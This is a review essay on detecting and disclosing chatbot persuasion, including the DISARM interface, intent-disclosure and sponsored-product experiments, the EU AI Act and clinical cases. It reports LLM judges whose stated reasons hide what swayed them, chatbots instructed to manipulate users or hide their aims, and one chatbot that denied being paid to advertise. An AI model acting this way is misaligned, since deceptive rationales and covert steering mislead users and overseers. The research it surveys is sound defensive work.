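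LLM judges don't work this way, but a developer can replace "gamble" with "choice" and check whether the flag disappears. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly tests models that answer questions, by identifying which concepts in a question affect the answer most and checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. As with the opposite-slant questions, the developer should run each version of the passage several times. Every run should also request a rationale, because asking for one can change the answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

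Explaining how a technique works on readers is easier, because experts can write and check one description per technique. But the description will be general, so it can't show that a particular patient was frightened.

The hardest question to answer is why the model wrote the sentence. A separate detector has only the finished text, which many different causes could have produced. Asking the chatbot doesn't reliably reveal the cause either. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites an argument that a model explains its answer through the same process that generated the answer, without any information about that process. A chatbot might say that it wrote "gamble" to convey urgency, but it could produce that explanation from the sentence alone. Experiments on the model's activations could provide better evidence, but they require access to the model and far more work than a single flag justifies.

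### Rationales that leave out the real reason

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the flag, and a rationale can be true without being faithful. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) illustrates the difference with films. Suppose a service recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar viewing histories liked it, but tells the user that it chose the film for its spy hero. The film does have a spy hero, but that isn't why the service chose it. If the service instead said that the film shares a Paris setting with *Casino Royale*, that would be a factual error, which is much easier for the user to catch.

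Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether six LLM judges give faithful reasons for their choices. Each judge read two responses to the same prompt, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The researchers attached a made-up label to each response, such as one dating it to 2025 or 1950, then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of Reddit answers. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels made that answer the newer one, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Its reasons never mentioned the dates, and the judges in the study typically cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

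A judge has to mention a label only when the label affected its choice, so a low rate of mentions isn't always a failure. But a gap of 30 percentage points means that swapping the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 choices, and it should have mentioned the dates in some of those. Claude 3 Haiku was even less faithful on pairs of stories, where the date labels shifted its choices by 71 points and it never mentioned them. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned dates in about half of their reasons on the Reddit answers. They almost never mentioned dates on the stories, although the labels still shifted their choices by about 30 points.

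GPT-4o was also influenced by a kind of appeal to authority. It chose the first response 62% of the time when that response was labeled as written by a human expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, but only 44% of the time when the labels were reversed.

These judges were comparing quality rather than looking for persuasion, but a detector could have the same fault. It might flag "Most cardiologists agree" when the prompt names a chatbot as the author but not when it names a hospital, and its rationale might cover only the wording in both cases. A developer can test for this by changing only the stated author.

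The judges in these tests are fairly old, but newer models may have the same problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reasoning models used hints to reach an answer but often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Asking another model to check the rationales isn't a reliable solution. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), models at best agreed moderately well with a legal expert about the quality of rationales, and that result is uncertain because the test used only 30 documents.

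### Asking the chatbot to explain its influence

Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues, in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, propose that chatbots explain the influence they exert. They start from Klenk's Indifference View, on which influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. Their solution is explanatory metadata, a set of notes that accompany each response. The notes come in four kinds:

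| Kind | What it explains | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | How the chatbot interpreted the question | "This formulation is based on points X and Y in your question" |
| Justificatory | The rules or constraints behind the response | A tutoring chatbot tells a student that it will help with an algebra problem instead of giving the solution |
| Causal | What produced the response | "this emerged because of semantic clustering with your topic keywords" |
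| Precautionary | How far the user should rely on the response | "this information has a confidence level of 85%" |

The informative note could be quite useful to the patient, especially if it showed how a different question would have changed the answer. The patient might learn that "What are my options?" would have brought up changes to diet. But the chatbot would be guessing unless it also answered that question.

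The justificatory note in the example is harmless because the tutor's goal is harmless. The tutor gives a friendly paraphrase of its instructions without revealing them, and a less scrupulous operator could have its chatbot do the same. A pharmacy might instruct its chatbot to promote one brand of statin, and the chatbot might write in its note that it wants to help the patient find an effective treatment. Showing the patient the instruction itself would be much more informative.

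The causal note is the only one of the four meant to explain what produced the response, and the example does this badly. "Semantic clustering" means grouping words by meaning, so the patient apparently learns that an answer about statins contains words related to statins. The note doesn't explain why the answer uses the word "gamble".

Petrocchi and colleagues concede in a footnote that the system influencing the user also writes the explanation, and they leave this problem to future research. The gap is serious because, as they warn, companies can use explanations to look open while steering users towards what benefits the company. If a chatbot chose an explanation because it was reassuring, the explanation would itself be manipulative on the Indifference View.

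The precautionary note is useful only if the number is calibrated, meaning that if a chatbot gives 200 statements a confidence of 85%, about 170 of them are true. If only 120 are true, the label makes the chatbot look much more reliable than it is. Even a calibrated number wouldn't reveal selective framing, since a selectively framed fact can be certainly true.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites an earlier experiment, by several of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when they had good information about uncertainty than when they had a prediction alone. But it also cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. A percentage inside a fluent paragraph may not be enough to correct this overestimate.

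Petrocchi and colleagues had not built or tested any of this. Their technical roadmap consists of pseudocode (a program outline in near-English) and plans for experiments. In the pseudocode, the software first generates a response and collects data, including the words that mattered most, a confidence score, the rules that applied, alternative answers and the user's profile. Separate modules then write each kind of note, and the software adds the notes to the response.

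Some of these steps would be difficult to carry out. One is to identify the important words from the model's internal state, but the researchers plan to include GPT-4 and Claude, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Another is to look up which rules the model activated, but a language model has no list of rules to look up apart from the operator's written instructions.

The planned evaluation has two main parts. In one, users rate how far they agree with statements such as "I trust this explanation", so a convincing explanation would score well whether or not it was faithful. The other compares the quality of people's decisions with and without the notes, which would be a much better test.

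### Which rationales people prefer

Markiewicz and colleagues tested how well models find emotional techniques and ran a second study of how people judge the models' explanations. Four annotators compared 154 pairs of explanations from the resulting dataset, EmoSocInflu. The explanations in each pair came from different models but covered the same technique in the same dialogue. The annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria, then chose the one they preferred, both, or neither.

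The table shows how often the preferred explanation also had the higher rating. The last column gives the reliability of the annotators' average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Criterion | Preferred explanation rated higher | Reliability of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 81.2% | 0.71 |
| Soundness | 74.3% | 0.63 |
| Cognitive coherence (logical consistency) | 58.5% | 0.36 |
| Comprehensibility | 53.8% | 0.33 |

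Completeness and soundness best predicted which explanations annotators preferred. The other two criteria may matter more than their scores suggest, because the models differed least on them and the measure counts a tie as a failure. The same annotators rated the explanations and chose between them, so those who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything. The results therefore can't show that making an explanation more complete would make people prefer it.

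Annotators preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation in 223 of the 347 comparisons that included one, not counting those where they chose neither. The explanations from all four models averaged 44 words and were mostly at college reading level. Neither length nor reading difficulty was related to preference, but the annotators were graduates in their twenties who had studied social influence. Patients might care much more about readability.

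The soundness ratings don't measure faithfulness, although the paper describes soundness as staying faithful to how the model works. To rate soundness, annotators were told to judge only how "sound/credible" an explanation was. They saw the dialogue and the two explanations, but no evidence of what had led the model to name the technique. If a detector flagged a sentence only because it contained the word "gamble", annotators might still rate a rationale about unexplained danger higher than an accurate explanation that pointed to the word.

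The prompt also had the models list the techniques before explaining them. These were not reasoning models, so the explanations couldn't have influenced which techniques they had already listed. The explanations might still have been accurate, but the study included no way to check this.

One of the paper's examples shows that a plausible explanation can address a different passage from the one experts marked. Susan warns a nanobot called Argon that this is its last chance, and Argon threatens to turn the whole city into jelly. The experts marked Susan's warning as the appeal to fear, but Claude's and Llama's explanations are both about Argon's threat. The detections still counted as correct because the models only had to name a technique that appeared somewhere in the dialogue. The models' reading may be better, since Argon's threat is obvious, but a tool that highlighted Susan's words and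 displayed either explanation would confuse its users.

The study also included only techniques that at least two models had correctly named. In the first study, about half of the techniques that GPT-4o named were wrong, so a real tool would give rationales for many mistaken flags. The annotators never saw a rationale for a mistaken flag, so the study doesn't show whether people would find such rationales less convincing.

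### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Research on other tasks suggests that explanations of wrong answers can be quite convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked the second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions. They instructed models, now several generations old, to convince an audience that this answer was right. Online workers rated how convincing the answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

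With GPT-4's explanations, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and ChatGPT (3.74 to 3.84) were much smaller. But the comparison between models is doubtful, because the initial ratings were for the same answers without explanations, so they should have been about equal. Some of the "wrong" answers were also easy to defend. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the researchers counted "trouble" as wrong because the official answer was "control".

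A GPT-4 judge found that over 60% of the explanations for these questions presented facts or evidence selectively. This is partly because the prompt instructed the models to argue strongly and not to acknowledge that other answers were possible. A flagging tool wouldn't include such an instruction, but asking a model to justify a flag already chosen is a similar task.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) separates the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict it supports. In the study, 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The feedback was sometimes deceptive, labelling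 a false headline true or a true one false.

Deceptive verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason increased both effects by over 40%, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This finding is weaker, because they hadn't planned the comparison in advance and the two kinds of explanation didn't have equal room to change beliefs. A person who already leans towards the truth can move further when a deceptive explanation contradicts their belief than when an honest one confirms it.

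Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when the reason given didn't logically support the verdict. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. Scores on a test of careful thinking didn't predict who would resist deceptive explanations, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline that came with one. The researchers had selected the better explanations from GPT-3's output, so unselected ones might have had less effect, though current models presumably write better ones.

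The May 2026 experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* used explanations that weren't meant to deceive. The 320 participants read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Depending on the group, the prediction appeared alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

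None of the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Reliance seemed to level off or fall with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected it to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

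This suggests that adding a rationale to a flag will make people more likely to accept it, even when the flag is wrong, and that a neutral tone won't prevent this. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments tested flags for persuasive techniques. A flag may also be easier to check than a verdict on a headline, since the reader can see the flagged sentence. Before releasing a tool, developers should show people rationales for both right and wrong flags and measure how often they reject each kind.

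Danry and colleagues' result on faulty logic suggests that it may also help if readers can follow and check a rationale's reasoning. For the statin answer, a rationale could read: "This sentence calls waiting a gamble. The answer gives no estimate of how likely a heart attack is if you wait." The patient can confirm both statements by rereading the answer. "The chatbot is trying to scare you into taking this drug" would be a poor rationale, because it is a guess about the chatbot's aim and is itself a fear appeal.

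## What users can be shown, and whether it changes their minds

A correct flag with a good rationale doesn't help if the reader overlooks it or isn't influenced by it. Four experiments are relevant here, but only one showed people named persuasive techniques. In the other three, people learned that they were talking to an AI, that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, or that a product was sponsored.

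### DISARM as a user meets it

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes DISARM, a chat interface that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation. The chat looks ordinary at first. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a tactic, so the user can see that the pressure began before the warning. After a short tutorial, the user chooses what to open.

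From then on, every reply that uses a tactic has a small tag beneath it with the type of pressure. Clicking on the reply opens a "scan" with four pieces of information:

- the phrase that contains the tactic, highlighted in the reply itself;
- the name of the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, from a list of 17;
- a sentence on how the tactic may be affecting the reader;
- a hidden incentive that the tactic may serve, with a short description.

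While a scan is open, other replies with the same type of pressure stand out and the rest fade, so the user can scroll back and look for a pattern. A summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic, counts of tactics and incentives, and a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. The summary stays collapsed in a corner of the chat, and its button wiggles and gains a badge whenever another manipulative reply arrives.

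For the statin answer, a display like this might put an "emotional" tag under the reply and highlight "Waiting is a gamble". The scan would label the fear appeal and, if a pharmacy ran the chatbot, add a note that the pharmacy may profit from a quick decision.

The first prototype had a panel that stayed open beside the conversation, with running counts of flagged messages, tactics and incentives, and a list of every example so far. Smith and colleagues tested it with 12 volunteers, who rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred the tags, which took no effort to read, and opened scans when they wanted to know more. The first warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the reply it was about. The researchers therefore removed the panel, delayed the warning and put a shorter summary behind a button. The volunteers were all between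 22 and 35 and had or were studying for a degree, so the final design may suit other people less well.

### Flags taken from the chatbot's own plan

DISARM takes its flags from a plan the chatbot writes before each reply, rather than detecting tactics in the text. Each plan commits the chatbot to at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The researchers built this manipulative chatbot using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and gave it a harmful aim for each topic, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. They wanted to test the effect of disclosure without a detector's mistakes affecting the results.

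The plan that the chatbot writes before its reply gives DISARM better evidence of the chatbot's purpose than the reply's wording alone. The chatbot could use the plan while writing the reply, whereas an explanation requested afterwards may be a guess. However, the reply may not follow the plan, or may use a second technique that the plan doesn't mention.

The researchers also tried an ordinary detector. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. An LLM judge's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11, so they gave up on it. DISARM therefore can't run on ChatGPT or Claude in its present form, because outsiders have no access to the plans it needs. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would presumably not disclose those plans.

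### What DISARM changed

For the main experiment, Smith and colleagues recruited 488 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each rating. They then picked one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and exchanged seven to ten messages with the manipulative chatbot. DISARM was included in the chat window for 238 participants, and the other 250 had a plain chat window.

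Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by an average of 15.3 points in the plain chat and 3.3 points with DISARM. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The paper's headline figure of 78% less belief shift is calculated from the two averages.

DISARM also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the plain chat, and they rated its advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). They were less inclined to act on the advice, though this effect was smaller than the effects on how ethical and reliable the chatbot seemed. On average, the beliefs of people with DISARM barely changed, but their confidence in them rose by about 11 points, as it did in the plain chat group.

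It's hard to say how much of this was due to the flags. Participants got a notice, a tutorial, tags, highlights, explanations and a summary, and the notice alone might have accounted for most of the effect. The study's software had also warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their second rating to fit. Two extra groups would help to settle this, one that saw only the notice and another that saw the full interface with flags on randomly chosen phrases. If random flags protected people just as well, the accuracy of the flags would hardly matter to the result.

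Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with the content of the advice, and 24% tried to redirect the chatbot, for instance by asking for other options. Fewer than 5% challenged its motives. The researchers take this as a sign that awareness doesn't always lead to resistance.

That may be right, but the 40% is probably too high as a measure of how people behave once they have seen a warning. The notice appeared only after the third reply, and the conversations averaged about eight messages, so roughly a third of the messages came before any disclosure. People who resisted less shifted more towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). But people who found the advice convincing would have had less reason to argue with it, so the correlation doesn't show that arguing protected anyone.

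### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

A much simpler disclosure also had a large effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot in late July 2026. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was instructed to argue for an assigned position using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants were split into three groups that differed only in the information around the chat. In all three, the chatbot had the same instructions and the conversation was presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

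| Group | Card before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | 12.6 |
| AI label | The EU's "AI generated" badge, and a text explaining that the partner is an AI chatbot, not a person, and that all its messages are AI-generated | "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | The same card, plus the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, its instruction to hide this goal, the first part of its prompt word for word, and the methods it would use | "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 |

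The AI label made practically no difference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it wasn't new information to them. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen.

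Adding the intent disclosure cut the rise in support by 6.8 points, or roughly half, compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues, although the method pulls the estimates for single issues towards the overall average. People who saw the disclosure also reported arguing back more in their heads, which fits the persuasion knowledge model. They didn't leave sooner and, if anything, wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

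The disclosure made participants think less of the chatbot and the campaign behind it. They rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. Anger barely changed. A campaign that used a chatbot with secret instructions might well deserve this reaction, but a health service encouraging vaccination might face a similar one, which would give honest organisations a reason to avoid the disclosure too.

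Since the card contained several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which mattered. The disclosure that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may have had the largest effect. A chatbot that argued openly would have no such instruction to disclose, so its card might put people off less. The researchers also chose issues on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion, and they measured the effect only straight after the chat. Even with its instructions on display, the chatbot moved people by 6.3 points.

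### Sponsored products in a chat

The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* gives a less encouraging result. In it, 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

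| What participants used | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a briefing that the chatbot would promote some books | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% |

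The labels and briefing lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, but the interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points. One group took part in January 2026 and the other in February, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one from a single randomised experiment.

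Even after the briefing, only 39.9% of participants in the labelled group reported noticing any bias in the recommendations, compared with 22.3% of those who got the sales pitch without labels. Perhaps some didn't consider openly announced promotion to be bias. But when the researchers later explained the full purpose of the experiment, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about 5 points in the labelled group, as it did in the other groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, so participants in the labelled group had apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

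The way the chatbot described the other books may have influenced people's choices. It often attached caveats to books that weren't sponsored, or gave them a flat line or two while praising the sponsored one at length. These patterns were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, but they may not have caused the choices, because the researchers didn't control how often the chatbots used them. Labeling the sponsored book doesn't help much with this, because some of the slanted text describes the unlabeled books. In some conversations, the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

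People can also miss a label. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 for everyday writing and planning tasks. Some saw no advertisements, while others got replies with products worked into the text, either unlabelled or with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. Of the 58 people in the labelled groups, 29 neither noticed nor clicked the link, 27 noticed it, and four clicked it. The paper's counts don't quite add up, but about half missed the label on any reading.

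Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands but often took them for ordinary suggestions, and some thought the links were references supporting the answer. One person who saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular. People who became suspicious were more likely to ask the chatbot about it than to click on the link. Asking isn't a safe way to find out, because one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A tool that displays a disclosure next to a chat therefore also needs to make sure the chatbot doesn't contradict it.

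### Why the results differ

The difference between the two experiments is probably real, rather than a result of the shopping experiment being too small to detect an effect like that of the intent disclosure. If the labels and briefing had halved the chatbot's influence, the share choosing a sponsored book would have dropped from 61.2% to about 44%, halfway to the figure for the neutral chatbot. That 17-point drop falls slightly outside the interval.

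Poor visibility only partly explains why the labels failed. Half of the people in Tang and colleagues' labelled groups missed a small link, so it could hardly have protected them. But nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered the AI label, and it still had no effect.

What people learned from the disclosure seems to matter more. They already knew they were talking to an AI, but not that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds without telling them or, with DISARM, that it might have a hidden agenda. A "Sponsored" label falls in between. It shows that somebody has an interest in the product, but shoppers see these labels so often that they may have stopped drawing conclusions from them. On this account, a disclosure works if it gives people a new reason to doubt what they are reading.

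However, the briefing also warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books, which is quite close to an intent disclosure. This warning may have had so little effect because the stakes were low. The software had chosen the sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so on average they were as good as the others. A shopper who liked the sound of a novel had no strong reason to reject it because it was sponsored, whereas someone who finds out that a chatbot is steering their savings into risky investments has a very good reason to ignore its advice.

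How each experiment measured influence could matter as well. A person with a slight doubt can move a slider down by five points, but in a choice between books, the same doubt shows up only if it changes which book they pick. Timing looks less important, since the intent disclosure came before the chat and DISARM's first notice came partway through, and both had large effects. But no experiment varied the timing alone.

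### Notices, labels and highlighted passages

None of these experiments compared a general notice with labels on single responses or with highlighted passages, and DISARM used all three together. The three methods have different requirements, and each suits a different kind of influence.

A general notice is the easiest to show because it needs no detector. The operator only has to reveal the chatbot's instructions, and the UK experiment suggests that this can remove about half of the chatbot's influence. But a notice covers the whole conversation, so a patient who reads one above the statin answer still doesn't know whether to doubt the cardiologists, the "third" or the gamble.

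A notice of intent is also possible only when the chatbot has been instructed to persuade. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, chatbots used persuasive techniques in nearly every message without being told to. An operator could still warn users that the chatbot may use persuasive techniques, but this would be true of every chatbot, and people might give the warning no more attention than they gave the AI label.

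Labels on single responses make the warning more specific. In the DISARM interviews, one volunteer had felt pushed by the chatbot but couldn't tell how, and the tag made the pressure more apparent. Only the "Sponsored" labels have separate test results, and they did poorly. They identified sponsored products rather than persuasive techniques, so the results may not apply to a tag such as "emotional pressure".

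Highlighted passages are the most specific of the three, and they let readers check a flag for themselves. The DISARM volunteers wanted the relevant words marked in the original message, not in a separate view. Highlights are also the most useful for techniques that nobody asked the chatbot to use, since there is no hidden instruction to reveal. But there is no evidence yet that highlights change beliefs any more than a notice does. They also need a specific phrase to mark. A tool could highlight "by a third" and add that the answer leaves out the starting risk, but the flat descriptions in the bookshop had no such phrase.

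### Side effects of warnings

The most obvious risk is that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. Smith and colleagues cite research on computer security warnings in which this happened, and their volunteers thought repeated interruptions could become a burden, so the final version of DISARM interrupts the user only once. They mention, as do Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, that the effects of their disclosures could fade with repeated use. Neither paper tests this, because each participant had a single conversation. There is therefore no direct evidence of how quickly people would tire of technique flags, though they would presumably tire sooner of a tool that flagged nearly every response.

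Users may also assume that text without a flag is safe. If a tool highlights "Waiting is a gamble" and misses "by a third", the patient may take the number as neutral because the tool appears to have checked the answer. None of the four experiments measured this. DISARM would suit a test of this, since its flags covered at most one tactic per reply. Researchers could leave a known technique unflagged and compare how people respond to it when other parts of the reply are flagged and when the same reply has no flags.

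Smith and colleagues raise a related concern, which they call a "protective honeypot". Users who see warnings may feel protected and keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. Their experiment couldn't show whether this happens, because it required every participant to send at least seven messages.

Flags could also make people distrust good advice. The most serious gap in the evidence for DISARM is that it can't rule this out, because every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim. An interface that merely taught people to ignore whatever a chatbot recommends would have produced the same drop in belief shift. To test for this, researchers would need to add a chatbot that gives sound advice in persuasive language. Suppose both chatbots shift people's beliefs by 15 points without flags. If flags cut this to 3 points for the harmful chatbot and 13 for the sound one, they help people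 tell the two apart. If flags cut it to 3 points for both, a patient who needs a statin might be better off without the tool.

There are some hints that distrust does spread. After the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone, participants who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind. In Tang and colleagues' study, people rated GPT-4o's replies lower on every quality in the questionnaire, including helpfulness, when the advertisements had labels, although the same system produced the replies. The groups had only about 30 people each, so this is weak evidence.

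The chatbot in the UK experiment relied mainly on factual claims, and the disclosure made those claims less persuasive. The paper doesn't report how many of them were true. If most were, people who discounted them because of the disclosure may have ended up less well informed. A smaller attitude shift therefore isn't always an improvement.

Disclosure can backfire by making people feel more pressure to follow advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies of advisers who revealed a conflict of interest. In some, people felt this pressure even though they trusted the advice less, perhaps because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. Neither DISARM nor the intent disclosure seems to have had this effect on average, and it may be weaker with a chatbot, because people have less reason to be polite to one.

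### What EU law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act apply to persuasive chatbots. Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Most techniques that a flagging tool would mark fall far short of this. For example, a chatbot that says "Waiting is a gamble" while giving sound advice is very unlikely to break the law.

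Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. It doesn't require providers to disclose which beliefs the chatbot is promoting or to point out persuasive techniques. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow the logic of this article, and it had no measurable effect on persuasion. People may still want to know that they are talking to a machine for other reasons, and a label may be more useful where the machine is harder to recognise.

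Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model for stronger rules. It requires political advertisements to be identifiable as such, to name their sponsor, and to explain how they use personal data if they use it to target people. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, and similar rules for them would be hard to enforce because an operator could display a harmless purpose while giving the chatbot different instructions. The researchers therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit, which would mean giving someone outside the company access to the instructions.

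## What clinicians and patients need to see

When a patient brings a chatbot's answer to an appointment, the doctor is trained to judge it but may have only a few minutes to do so. The patient has more time but usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and is the one who suffers if it's wrong. This is probably common. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which one in three people used AI for advice on their physical or mental health.

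In *Accountability for large language models in health care*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) describe a patient who follows a chatbot's advice on how urgently to seek care and is diagnosed too late. The patient can end up with nobody answerable for the harm, because the clinician didn't write the advice, the hospital had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the company that sold it disclaims clinical liability. They argue that a human check only counts if clinicians have the time and authority to reject what the model wrote. A flagging tool that gives clinicians more to read could leave them less time to do so.

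### When persuasion is part of good care

Doctors often persuade patients, and a doctor who made no effort to keep someone on a medicine they needed would be doing the job badly. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, use a well-known classification of doctor–patient relationships to ask how much persuasion is appropriate. With the statin decision as the example, the four types are:

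- The *paternalistic* doctor decides what is best and urges the patient to do it.
- The *informative* doctor gives the risks with and without the drug and leaves the choice to the patient.
- The *interpretive* doctor also helps the patient work out what matters to them, such as how much they would mind taking a tablet every day.
- The *deliberative* doctor discusses which of those values deserve more weight, and may argue for the drug without forcing the decision.

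Zohny and colleagues suggest that patients could choose how much persuasion they are willing to accept. A flagging tool could use the same setting, since a patient who has asked for a firm recommendation has little use for a notice that the answer contains one. But patients may not know what they want, and an overwhelmed patient may find it hard to resist a doctor who argues for a treatment.

To show that a chatbot could play all four roles, the researchers had GPT-4 write a conversation of each type about a woman with breast cancer. They didn't test the conversations on patients. The informative doctor makes an emotional appeal by saying that removing the whole breast "may provide peace of mind". None of the excerpts in the paper gives a rate of survival or recurrence. So choosing the informative type doesn't guarantee an informative answer, and a tool would still need to check for these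 rates.

### Skin diagnoses by doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared how lay people and primary care physicians use an AI system's explanations. The study concerns diagnoses, but it is useful here because a tool that flags persuasive techniques and gives its reasons also presents users with an AI judgment and an explanation.

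The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier had diagnosed 10 of the 12 correctly. Depending on the group, its diagnosis came with only a confidence score, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images. In half the conditions, participants answered first and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In the other half, they saw the diagnosis first.

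On average, lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI's help. Their results with help differed greatly depending on whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

| What came with the AI's diagnosis | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
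| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

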